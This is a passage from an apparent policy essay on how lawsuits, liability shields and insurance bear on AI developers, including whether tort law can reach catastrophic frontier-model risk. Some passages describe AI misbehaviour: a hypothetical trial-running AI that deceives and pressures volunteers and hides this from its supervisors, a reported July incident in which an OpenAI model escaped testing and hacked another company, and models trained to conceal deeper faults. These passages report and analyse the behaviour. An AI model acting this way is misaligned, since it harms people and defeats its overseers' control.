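Anthropic and Google have also lost fights to stay in federal court. Reddit accuses Anthropic of improperly collecting its users' posts to train models. In March 2026, a judge returned that suit to state court because each claim involved more than copying, so federal copyright law did not displace the claims (Weld, *Reddit's AI Scraping Suit Sent Back To State Court*, 2026). In July, a judge returned a radio journalist's claim that a Google AI product imitated his voice to state court for a similar reason (Mealey's, *Federal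 Judge Remands To State Court Journalist's Claim Google Copied Voice*, 2026).

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, persuaded a judge to keep Florida's suit against it in federal court because the company distributes advertisements to teenagers for the Department of Homeland Security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*. Frontier developers also sell to federal agencies and could try the same argument, but they would have to connect those sales to the lawsuit, which is difficult if the suit concerns a chatbot's private conversations with a teenager.

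Consolidation can also move a case out of the court the plaintiff chose. Florida sued Meta over children's privacy in a federal court in Florida, but the case joined the others in Oakland. When Florida asked for the case to be sent back for trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that states must generally bring claims under the federal children's privacy law where the defendant is located (Bloomberg Government, *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*).

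OpenAI sometimes prefers state court to federal court. In March 2026 it asked a federal judge in San Francisco to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide, arguing that the coordinated state proceeding should go first, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). The judge let the suit continue. OpenAI's different requests make sense if it wants to defend itself in as few proceedings as possible.

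### Is a chatbot's answer someone else's speech?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for content that others provide, such as user posts, but not for content the company helped create. This makes it an awkward defence for chatbot companies, because their own models write the answers. Fortune (2025) cites an expert view that the protection "almost certainly" doesn't extend to AI-generated content. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, argues that it does, comparing AI systems to the recommendation algorithms that courts have treated as neutral tools.

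A related question arose in *Bouck v. Meta*, which concerned advertisements made with Meta's generative AI tools. The judge let the plaintiffs proceed on the theory that the tools could make Meta a creator of unlawful advertisements. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think this was wrong, because a tool works the same way whether or not an advertiser uses it unlawfully. Their firm's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the ruling doesn't bind other courts and that the judge made no findings of fact.

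Section 230 has not kept social media companies from trial, even though they have a better claim to it because their users write the posts. In November 2025 a Los Angeles judge rejected Meta's argument that the plaintiffs were complaining about other people's content (Superior Court of California, 2025). The ruling sent three cases to bellwether trials (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). The first of those trials produced the $6 million verdict. In February 2026 another California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok under Section 230 (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers avoid Section 230 by suing over an app's design, such as an endless feed, and the same approach suits claims about a chatbot's memory or flattery.

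### Free speech, misuse and defective products

Character.AI and Google raised a free speech defense in *Garcia*, where the judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected. OpenAI is now raising a First Amendment defense against a suit by a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI also argues that it can't be liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

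Both sides can cite cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because strict product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), another appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers because the publisher had conceded that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI's argument is stronger when ChatGPT gives a fact that anyone could look up than when it helps one person develop a plan over several weeks.

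Companies also blame users for misusing the product. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and pointed to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It said its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In California, a product's maker generally has to plan for misuse it can foresee. OpenAI will find it hard to call conversations about self-harm unforeseeable, since it has published an estimate of how often they happen. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a developer also can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

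The argument that software isn't a product may narrow a case without ending it. In 2023 the judge overseeing California's social media cases held that the apps were not products but let the families' negligence claims proceed. A jury later found Meta and YouTube liable. National Law Review expects the main questions in the San Francisco cases to reach appeals courts before the end of the decade.

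OpenAI won a lawsuit by Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, who sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. The judge ruled without a trial in May 2025, finding that OpenAI's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and that its work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent (Quinn Emanuel). The ruling gives developers a reason to warn users and improve accuracy. Google tried to get a similar claim by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, but in July 2026 a Delaware judge left the new questions about AI undecided (Claims Journal, 2026). Warnings may help less in a suicide case, where the family is complaining about months of conversation rather than one false statement.

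### Asking lawmakers for protection

The proposed Stop the Climate Shakedowns Act (2026) would shield energy companies from liability in both pending and future cases. Republicans in Congress were introducing bills to protect fossil fuel companies three weeks before the Boulder argument, according to Inside Climate News' page for Kusnetz (2026), *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*. Such a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans have 53 seats.

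A legal shield can work well, as it has for gun makers. Dozens of American cities sued them from 1998 onwards. In 2005 Congress barred most suits over crimes committed with guns and required courts to dismiss those already under way. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on that statute to unanimously reject Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson. But the statute lets people sue a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue Remington, and the case settled for $73 million in 2022. If Congress gave AI developers a shield with a similar exception, suits over false safety claims would probably survive.

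Legislation can protect a company that has lost a preliminary ruling, before any court has decided whether it did wrong. New Zealand's government decided in 2026 to legislate against civil claims for climate damage. The country's Supreme Court had ruled two years earlier that Mike Smith, a Māori climate campaigner, could take the dairy company Fonterra and other large emitters to trial. Ministers argued that Parliament should set climate policy and that the claims made businesses uncertain about their obligations. The German state of Bavaria has proposed restricting civil climate suits against companies, but only the national legislature can change the relevant law.

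AI developers mostly ask for a single national set of rules. They say fifty sets of state rules would slow them down, burden small companies most and help China catch up. OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws in March 2025. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Later that year, an attempt to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws also failed.

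President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department set it up in January 2026, and in April joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law is invalid. The order also told officials to leave child-safety laws out of the national legislation they were drafting. The order therefore offers OpenAI little help against parents or against attorneys general who rely on ordinary consumer protection law.

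The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress would go further. One was to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress applied that to damages as well as fines, it could help OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State cases, where users committed the crimes. By contrast, in September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed treating AI systems as products and letting people sue over them in federal court. An earlier Hawley bill to deny generative AI the protection of Section 230 failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Fortune.

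A 2026 bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would protect a frontier developer from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to publish safety reports, and would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill as a step towards consistent national rules, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would not cover any of the injury suits described so far, because each involves far fewer than 100 victims.

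Companies and their executives also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants national AI rules, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger AI rules. The spending gives candidates a reason to listen to donors, but the 99–1 vote suggests that money alone doesn't secure preemption.

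The companies' case for uniformity is reasonable for testing and reporting requirements, since repeating similar tests for fifty states would waste money. It is much weaker for ordinary liability. Carmakers sell the same models nationwide while facing fifty states' rules on negligence and defective products. A national standard could also be strict, so the need for one doesn't by itself justify shielding companies from liability.

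### Suing and subpoenaing critics

A lawsuit that aims to silence a critic through legal costs is often called a SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". Many American states have laws that let a judge dismiss a SLAPP early and make the company that sued pay the critic's legal fees, so companies have a reason to choose carefully where they sue.

Energy Transfer, an American pipeline company, sued Greenpeace in federal court in 2017 over protests against its Dakota Access pipeline. After a judge dismissed the case in 2019, the company sued again in state court in North Dakota, which has no anti-SLAPP law. In March 2025 a jury near the site of the protests awarded the company more than $660 million, which the judge later cut to about $345 million. Energy Transfer says the case was about unlawful conduct and false statements, not free speech. Greenpeace International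 has sued the company in Amsterdam, partly under new EU anti-SLAPP rules.

X, which now belongs to the same corporate group as the AI developer xAI, sued critics in two states with different results. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California, accusing it of improperly collecting data for reports that drove away advertisers. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 under California's anti-SLAPP law, writing that X was trying to punish the center for its speech. X brought a similar suit against Media Matters, a media watchdog, in Texas, where federal courts don't apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, and the judge let it proceed. X's companies also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 and blamed the cost of the litigation, which suggests that a company can gain from suing a critic even if it doesn't win.

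In 2025, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigned for California's frontier AI law, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding the groups opposing its restructuring, and that Encode had supported Musk's side in court. Encode said Musk had not funded it.

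A defendant may properly investigate whether a rival is secretly paying its critics, but requests about a state bill go well beyond that. The head of another group, the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the organization after the subpoena. But the demands drew wide press coverage and public criticism from a senior OpenAI employee, and California's governor signed the bill in September 2025 anyway.

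OpenAI's lawyers also asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with any videos and eulogies. Defendants often look for other explanations of a death, and friends and relatives may know of some. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. The request brought OpenAI more bad publicity, and there is no public sign so far that it has helped the company in court.

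### Keeping documents out of sight

Character.AI and Google avoided a public trial by settling *Garcia* and other cases on confidential terms. Families may want privacy too, and a company will often pay more for confidentiality. Garcia sued in Florida, where an agreement is void to the extent that it conceals a public hazard. Such hazards include dangerous products, so whether software is a product could matter even after a case has settled.

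Some companies try to keep damaging material from reaching a court. For years Google set many employees' internal chats to delete automatically after 24 hours, and it trained staff to write carefully because outsiders might read their messages in a lawsuit. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, Google said it had told employees to keep relevant chats. The judge found this inadequate and let the jury assume that the missing messages would have hurt Google. The jury ruled against the company in December 2023, though nobody can tell how much the missing chats affected the verdict.

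In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C. found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not withhold the advice as a confidential legal communication. Meta said the discussions were routine and appropriate. In Minnesota, the tobacco companies had to disclose their confidential legal papers for much the same reason.

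OpenAI has resisted giving copyright plaintiffs its users' conversations, citing privacy. The New York Times and other publishers wanted a sample of 20 million conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a message, so users had a real interest in the dispute. A magistrate judge still ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

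OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and some risked losing valuable shares if they refused. After journalists revealed this in May 2024, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares. The company released former employees from the agreements. California's frontier AI law now protects employees who report certain catastrophic risks, which makes it harder for developers to control information about those risks.

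### Which responses reduce the pressure?

A federal liability shield would do the most to reduce the pressure on AI companies, because it could end suits in every American court at once. It would also hurt foreign plaintiffs who sue in California, such as the Tumbler Ridge families. But Congress can't stop a Dutch or Canadian court from hearing a claim under its own law. If the shield blocked suits in America, campaigners would have more reason to sue abroad, where awards are usually smaller but a judge may still order a company to change its product.

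Procedural fights are more dependable because a company can start one without legislation. The delay they produce ranges from about three months for OpenAI in Florida to five years for the oil companies in Colorado. Legal defences have mostly failed to stop cases over harm to young users, though a single appeal could change that. Confidential settlements have worked well for companies because they end the strongest cases before a jury can award damages that would become a benchmark for the rest.

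Attempts to conceal information backfired most clearly. Google's deleted chats and Meta's legal advice gave their opponents new arguments in court, and OpenAI's exit agreements drew attention to what former employees might know. The subpoenas embarrassed OpenAI and didn't stop California's law, but a small non-profit that sees another lose its insurance may hesitate to criticise the company.

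## Can lawsuits reach the gravest risks from frontier models?

Most of the lawsuits AI companies now face concern harm that has already happened, but developers themselves warn that much worse could happen. A frontier model might help terrorists build a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control and cause damage on its own. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A trial after such a disaster would come too late, so lawsuits can help only if they change how developers train, test and release models beforehand.

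### Why a catastrophe is hard to sue over

A claim for damages needs somebody who has been hurt. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court let people claim damages in federal court if the bureau had sent their files to lenders and other businesses. It turned away 6,332 others whose files had never left the company, because a risk that had not become a harm was not enough. A court can sometimes forbid conduct before it hurts anyone, but the plaintiff must show that the danger is close, and experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The German judges who rejected Saúl Luciano Lliuya's climate claim thought a 1% chance of a flood within 30 years was too low.

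Victims would also have to prove what caused the harm. If terrorists consulted a chatbot while making a weapon, the families of the people it killed would have to show that the chatbot gave help the terrorists could not easily have found in a textbook or another company's model. They would also have to persuade a court that the developer should be liable for other people's crime. Some causes are too indirect for any court to impose liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI rushes to release a dangerous system in response. Nobody could plausibly sue Meta for the harm OpenAI's system caused.

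### When the company can't pay

Even a plaintiff with a perfect case can't collect more than the company and its insurers have. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and has no insurance. Each year it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Yearly saving |
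|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage to everyone | $10bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| Expected cost to the developer | $0.5bn | $0.25bn | $0.25bn |

A precaution might cost a developer $1 billion a year and prevent $5 billion a year in expected damage to the public. The law makes the developer liable for all the damage, but bankruptcy limits what it can lose to 5% of the total. The precaution would therefore save the developer only $250 million a year, leaving it $750 million worse off. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters where compensation would not be feasible.

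This has happened in the nuclear industry. Japanese law made plant operators liable without limit. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the plant's owner, TEPCO, could not pay the victims without government money, and the state took control of the company.

Insurance would increase what victims could collect, and higher premiums for risky developers would give them a reason to be careful. But insurers have become more reluctant to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which is 0.003% of the damage in the example. A month later, the paper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Since January 2026, insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative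 AI from general liability policies. They worry more about a single fault in a popular model producing thousands of claims at once than about one large claim.

### Charging companies for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has the best-known plan for addressing the problem. He argues that if a court can't make a company pay after a catastrophe, it should make the company pay when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe could have happened. The court would add this payment to the compensation as punitive damages.

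Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The punitive damages would be

0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

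or $20 million for each victim. That sum makes the company bear the full risk only if every use of such a dangerous system leads to a lawsuit. If half of them never come to light, each award has to be twice as large.

The plan therefore depends on how often near misses happen. For punitive damages to cover the whole risk,

award in each near miss = damage from a catastrophe ÷ near misses per catastrophe

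The developer in the earlier example, worth $500 billion and risking $10 trillion of damage, would face these awards:

| Near misses for every catastrophe | Award needed in each | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10bn | Yes |
| 100 | $100bn | Yes, at great cost |
| 20 | $500bn | Only with everything it has |
| 10 | $1tn | No |

With 100 near misses for every catastrophe, a precaution that halved the number of both would save the developer $5 billion a year, so it would be willing to spend $1 billion on it. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the developer would again ignore part of the risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do drugs.

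A company might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a model to avoid small, visible errors while leaving a deeper fault in place. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability could encourage this. He would base the award largely on how closely the small harm is linked to the large risk, so that a company saves most by taking precautions that reduce both. A jury would find that link very hard to measure.

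American law would have to change before any court could make such an award. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove. He says state courts could drop this requirement, but they can't override the limits the US Supreme Court has drawn from the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, which would include everyone who might have died in an imagined catastrophe. The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court upheld a $10 million award over $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have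 done far more damage.

Weil also wants frontier AI itself to be subject to strict liability, which the law already imposes on people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. In ordinary negligence cases, courts ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was speeding, and do not ask whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, Weil expects that a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that its safeguards could fail.

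### The case against relying on courts

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern how companies develop frontier models. Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, objects most to holding developers responsible for what their customers do. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. People can use intelligence for almost anything, so Ball sees no clear line between misuse a developer should have foreseen and misuse it could not have.

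He also has practical objections. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, and the facts of whichever case came first would decide what those standards covered. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half the money reaches the victims. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company involved. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone in America, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part. Finally, he fears that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months while they compete with China.

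Ball does accept that a developer probably should be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people online. The states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite a roughly similar incident from July, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

The two men disagree less about speed than one might expect. Weil concedes that courts may develop the rules too slowly, and wants legislatures to set them in advance. Companies would then know what they could owe before any case reached trial, and this would influence their behavior. He writes that his argument "should not be mistaken for an argument for judge-made law". The most developed argument for using liability to prevent catastrophe is therefore mainly an argument for new statutes. Campaigners' suits could put pressure on lawmakers to pass such statutes, but winning those suits would not create Weil's system.

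Weil partly answers the concern about expertise. Strict liability would spare courts from deciding how much testing is enough. Regulators also have to guess how dangerous a model is, and they have to do it before anything goes wrong, whereas a jury can study a system that has already failed. But the punitive damages he proposes would still require juries to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 0.02% instead of 0.2% in the drug trial, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and a jury would have no accepted method for determining which figure was right. Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge" and has asked safety researchers to work on it.

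Ball's comparison with the telephone is also weaker than it looks, because a chatbot writes half of the conversation, while a phone company only carries it, and the chatbot's developer can train it to refuse requests. Ball himself notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America.

His own plan would replace some lawsuits with inspections. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that passed could not face tort claims over its customers' misuse, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body were too lenient, the commission could cancel its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose the protection. Like Weil's plan, this one would need a legislature to enact it. Ball also suggests that lawmakers could limit the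 protection to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of damage. Developers would then still face ordinary lawsuits over a catastrophe, but they might be unable to pay the damages.

### Making companies keep records

Courts need to know what a developer tested, what it found and who decided to go ahead. Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for California's governor, cite the history of the tobacco industry to argue that companies should disclose this information early. Cigarette makers' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the evidence came out only after decades of illness and lawsuits. The report argues that if developers published their safety practices and outsiders checked them, careful companies could reduce their exposure to lawsuits and careless ones would be the most exposed.

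The comparison with tobacco companies has limits. The report says AI companies may not share their motives. Cigarettes were also already killing large numbers of people when the tobacco companies hid their research. A developer's tests for a catastrophe that has never happened give much weaker evidence, so its files may show a disagreement among engineers rather than a known danger.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, take a position between Weil and Ball. They want developers to document how they handle risks during development, including why they accept a risk. They point to aviation, where makers of flight software must keep records that let regulators trace how they wrote and tested it. They also warn against box-ticking, citing research that found Japan's nuclear industry followed its formal procedures before Fukushima while overlooking uncomfortable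 facts.

To persuade developers to accept such duties, Kierans and colleagues suggest borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what American nuclear companies owe after an accident. A developer that met the standard would get a similar cap. Weil rejects the idea because a cap removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, as engineers do with nuclear plants. His objection about incentives is sound if the developer could have paid more than the cap. A cap set near the value of everything the company owns would weaken its incentives very little, since bankruptcy already limits its losses, but it would also give the company little reason to accept the new duties.

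### Suing over a safety promise

The states' October suits against OpenAI mainly claim deception. Such a claim avoids most of the obstacles to suing over a catastrophe, because the state doesn't have to wait for one or prove what caused it. Fortune reported that Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", but a judge could rule for the state without deciding whether that threat is real.

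The states say OpenAI broke a promise to devote computing power to long-term risks. In July 2023 the company said it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It broke up the team responsible less than a year later. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also treat OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status as part of a façade of safety, and cite whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known of dangers in its products.

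Developers can protect themselves by promising less, as some companies accused of false environmental claims did. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI openly adjusted them for that reason, a state would struggle to call the change deceptive.

California's frontier AI law makes it harder for large developers to stay silent about catastrophic risk, because they must publish a safety framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risk. But each developer writes its own framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large frontier developer can earn in under an hour.

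### Suing over how a company tests

Iowa has gone further. Bernard and Hendrix report that its complaint includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which can take actions on a computer without a person directing each step. That count targets what a developer does before release, which other lawsuits have hardly touched. Iowa was preparing its case before the July incident. In April 2026 Steven Blankinship, the state's chief deputy attorney general, asked for approval to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI, with the firm's fee depending on the result.

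A judge hearing this count may ask what the test had to do with people in Iowa. The state's main claims are about what OpenAI told consumers, but a company tests an experimental model before any consumer uses it, and the victim in July was another AI company. If the count survives, Iowa could ask for documents about how OpenAI contains its agents and for an order changing its methods. Other states could then copy the claim.

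Florida is trying two other routes. In its Attorney General's complaint, the state asks a court to treat ChatGPT as a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that a judge can order a company to end, and to hold Sam Altman personally liable. No individual can pay for a catastrophe, but an executive who could lose his own money may think harder about approving a release. Nuisance claims over products have a mixed record. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

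### What smaller cases can bring to light

Some suits by injured users challenge company decisions that also affect larger risks. Jacob Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric care after ChatGPT, according to his complaint, encouraged a delusion that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) blames OpenAI's "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" and rush ChatGPT to market. If the case reaches discovery, his lawyers can ask who shortened the tests and why.

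A judge will probably limit such requests to tests relevant to Irwin's injury. That would include records about delusions and flattery, but probably not records about biological weapons. But if one manager cut the time for all the tests, the same emails would cover both kinds of test.

States can ask for records before they sue, as the Alabama Attorney General did in the August subpoena to OpenAI. Unlike an injured user, a state investigator doesn't have to connect each request to one person's harm. But the public may never see the documents unless the state sues or publishes them.

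### Using published standards in court

Safety frameworks can also help a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case, because a jury can use the company's own framework, or a competitor's, to judge whether the company took reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already carry legal weight in this way.

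They rely partly on a 1932 ruling about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm. The boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugboats had them, but the court still found the owner negligent because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. AI companies therefore can't excuse skipping a test merely by showing that their competitors skip it too.

A breach of a safety statute can help a plaintiff even more. California courts generally presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. No court has decided whether this presumption applies to breaches of the state's frontier AI law.

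Published standards can protect defendants too. If a developer follows every step in a recognised framework, a jury may conclude that it was careful enough. Weil prefers strict liability mainly for this reason, since even the best methods known today may not be good enough for a very capable model.

### Years in court, months between models

Frontier developers replace their models much faster than courts decide cases. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The last column of the table assumes a slower pace of one new model every three months.

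| Case | First filing | Binding result | Time taken | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States against tobacco companies | May 1994 | National settlement, November 1998 | 4½ years | 18 |
| *Milieudefensie v. Shell* | April 2019 | None that lasted, by December 2026 | More than 7½ years so far | About 30 |
| *Boulder v. Suncor and Exxon* | April 2018 | None by December 2026 | More than 8½ years so far | About 34 |
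| States against Meta | October 2023 | Consent judgment, August 2026 | Almost 3 years | 11 |

The table leaves out the 2021 order against Shell, which did not survive the appeal, and the 40 years of smokers' suits before Mississippi's.

A slow case can still be useful if it leads to an order about a procedure, which could apply to every later model. An order about one model would be out of date before it took effect. A judge could require a developer to let an outside auditor check its tests before each release, much as Meta's settlement provides for an auditor over several years. The order would need a way to update the tests, since a test that suits today's models may miss what the next ones can do.

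### Acting before the harm

A court can issue a temporary order while a case continues. The Amsterdam judge took five weeks to rule on Grok's sexualised images, and a San Francisco judge acted within a day to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked. Both cases involved an identifiable victim and a visible problem.

Someone trying to stop the release of a frontier model would usually have neither. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups had won restrictions on the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions, holding that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Almost every claim about an AI catastrophe concerns a possibility. State governments may find it easier to get injunctions in their own courts. California's Supreme Court held in 1983 that if the government will probably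 win under a law that provides for injunctions, judges should presume that the public's interest outweighs the defendant's.

The prospect of a lawsuit can influence a company before a court issues any order. According to the Iowa Attorney General, 15 states wrote to OpenAI within weeks of the July incident and told it to preserve its records, not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop the tests involved until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter could not force OpenAI to stop testing, but it made it hard for OpenAI to claim that it did not expect a lawsuit, and a company that expects one must keep relevant evidence.

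Fortune reported that by October OpenAI was reviewing what it called "misaligned models" and said it had found nothing close to the July incident. OpenAI might well have done this without the threat of lawsuits, because the incident was embarrassing and customers don't want agents that hack other companies. Fear of being sued is also weakest for the rarest harms. No court has made a company pay for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and managers who think the risk is tiny will expect to pay nothing.

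Weil's answer is to require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, since an insurer may be more cautious than the company. He was still proposing this in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026). A developer that could not get a policy would have to set aside enough of its investors' money or keep the model off the market. The price of the policy would affect the company before any accident or trial. But if insurers keep excluding AI, the requirement could stop even fairly safe models from reaching the market.

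### Would lawsuits help the least careful companies?

Lawsuits don't always target the most dangerous developer. The states suing OpenAI say ChatGPT has nearly half the American chatbot market, so it injures more users than a small competitor's product even if it is no more dangerous. A company that tests thoroughly and records its engineers' doubts also creates evidence for plaintiffs that a company that skipped the tests wouldn't have.

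Requiring every developer to test and keep records would reduce this unfairness, because missing records would then count against a company. This is the best argument for the middle position. Suits based on voluntary promises increase the unfairness, since they are easiest to bring against the companies that promised the most.

A competitor that no court can reach is a harder problem. Weil acknowledges that strong liability could push developers to move abroad, where judgments against them may be hard to enforce. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would sign one. Without such a treaty, a strict American rule might slow American companies but not a reckless foreign one. If that company's model caused a worldwide disaster, Americans would suffer too.

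This objection is serious for lawsuits that would delay a model for a year, but much weaker for lawsuits that make a developer secure its test systems or tell the truth about its results. Those changes take little time, and a company may find it easier to sell agents that stay under control. The Institute for Law & AI notes that liability also can't stop developers from hurrying because their rivals are hurrying, since no court would hold one company responsible for another's haste. A developer that wanted to slow down would need some assurance that its competitors would too, which a plaintiff suing one company can't provide.
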